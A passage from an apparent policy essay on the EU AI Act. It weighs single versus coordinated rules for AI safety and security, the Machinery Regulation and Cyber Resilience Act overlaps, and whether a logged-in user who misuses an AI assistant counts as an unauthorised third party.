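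Responsibility is also split between companies. The model's developer tests for catastrophes without knowing about the reactor. The assistant's builder does know about it but can't see how the developer trained the model. Article 25 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring the supplier of a model for a high-risk system to agree in writing with the provider on what information, technical access and help it will give. A builder could use that agreement to ask for jailbreak results on the exact version it uses. A plant whose assistant isn't high-risk would have to negotiate for the same thing without the Article 25 requirement.

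### One rule or several?

One advantage of a single rule for accidents and attacks is that nobody would need to decide whether the technician is a third party. The provider would have to show that its system is acceptably safe whatever the user's motive, so it couldn't leave the technician out of both its safety file and its security file.

European lawmakers have recently moved in the other direction, at least between laws. They wrote the AI Act as a general law across industries, then took machinery out of most of it before the high-risk rules had started to apply. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* describes the concern behind the change as overlapping rules, inconsistent interpretations and divergent enforcement. Inspectors who already know presses and robots can now assess the AI in them under one law. But the Commission has to copy the AI requirements into that law, and if it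 keeps the phrase "unauthorised third parties" unchanged, the uncertainty about the technician will remain.

Separate rules also suit the evidence better. A merged rule would still need different tests for honest mistakes and sabotage, and it might make things worse if companies satisfied it with a single average. *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* proposes criteria for matching the Act's requirements to the severity and uncertainty of each risk. These would allow a stricter test where an attacker could cause a disaster, without requiring it for every office tool.

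Coordinated rules have their own weakness, because one assessment can stand in for another. The Omnibus allows a high-risk system to be treated as meeting Article 15's cybersecurity requirements if it meets certain conditions under the Cyber Resilience Act, the EU's law on the security of digital products. This saves a second assessment. One condition is that the provider shows the system has reached the level of protection Article 15 requires, but an assessor used to passwords and software updates may not think to test what a logged-in user can get the model to do by prompting it. The safety team would then be relying on a security assessment that didn't cover that user, much as it does when it assumes a security environment.

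Coordinated rules seem better on balance, provided they share a clause on authorised users. The image ban already has suitable wording, because it counts foreseeable circumvention as misuse and makes the provider responsible for having safeguards that work. Article 9 also requires providers to consider how measures taken under the different requirements affect each other, so a regulator could ask for something like the plant's interaction argument without a new law.

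The shared clause would need to define a harm for each product, as the image ban does. For the plant assistant, the harm could be a request above the batch limit. For the chat assistant, lawmakers could start with the code's systemic risks and add a few smaller ones, such as instructions for poisoning a person. But they would have to decide how much help to nurses or novelists they were willing to lose. The Commission must publish guidelines on combining the AI Act with product laws by 1 August 2027, a year before the new machinery requirements must apply. It could use them to say whether a person with a valid login can count as an unauthorised third party.
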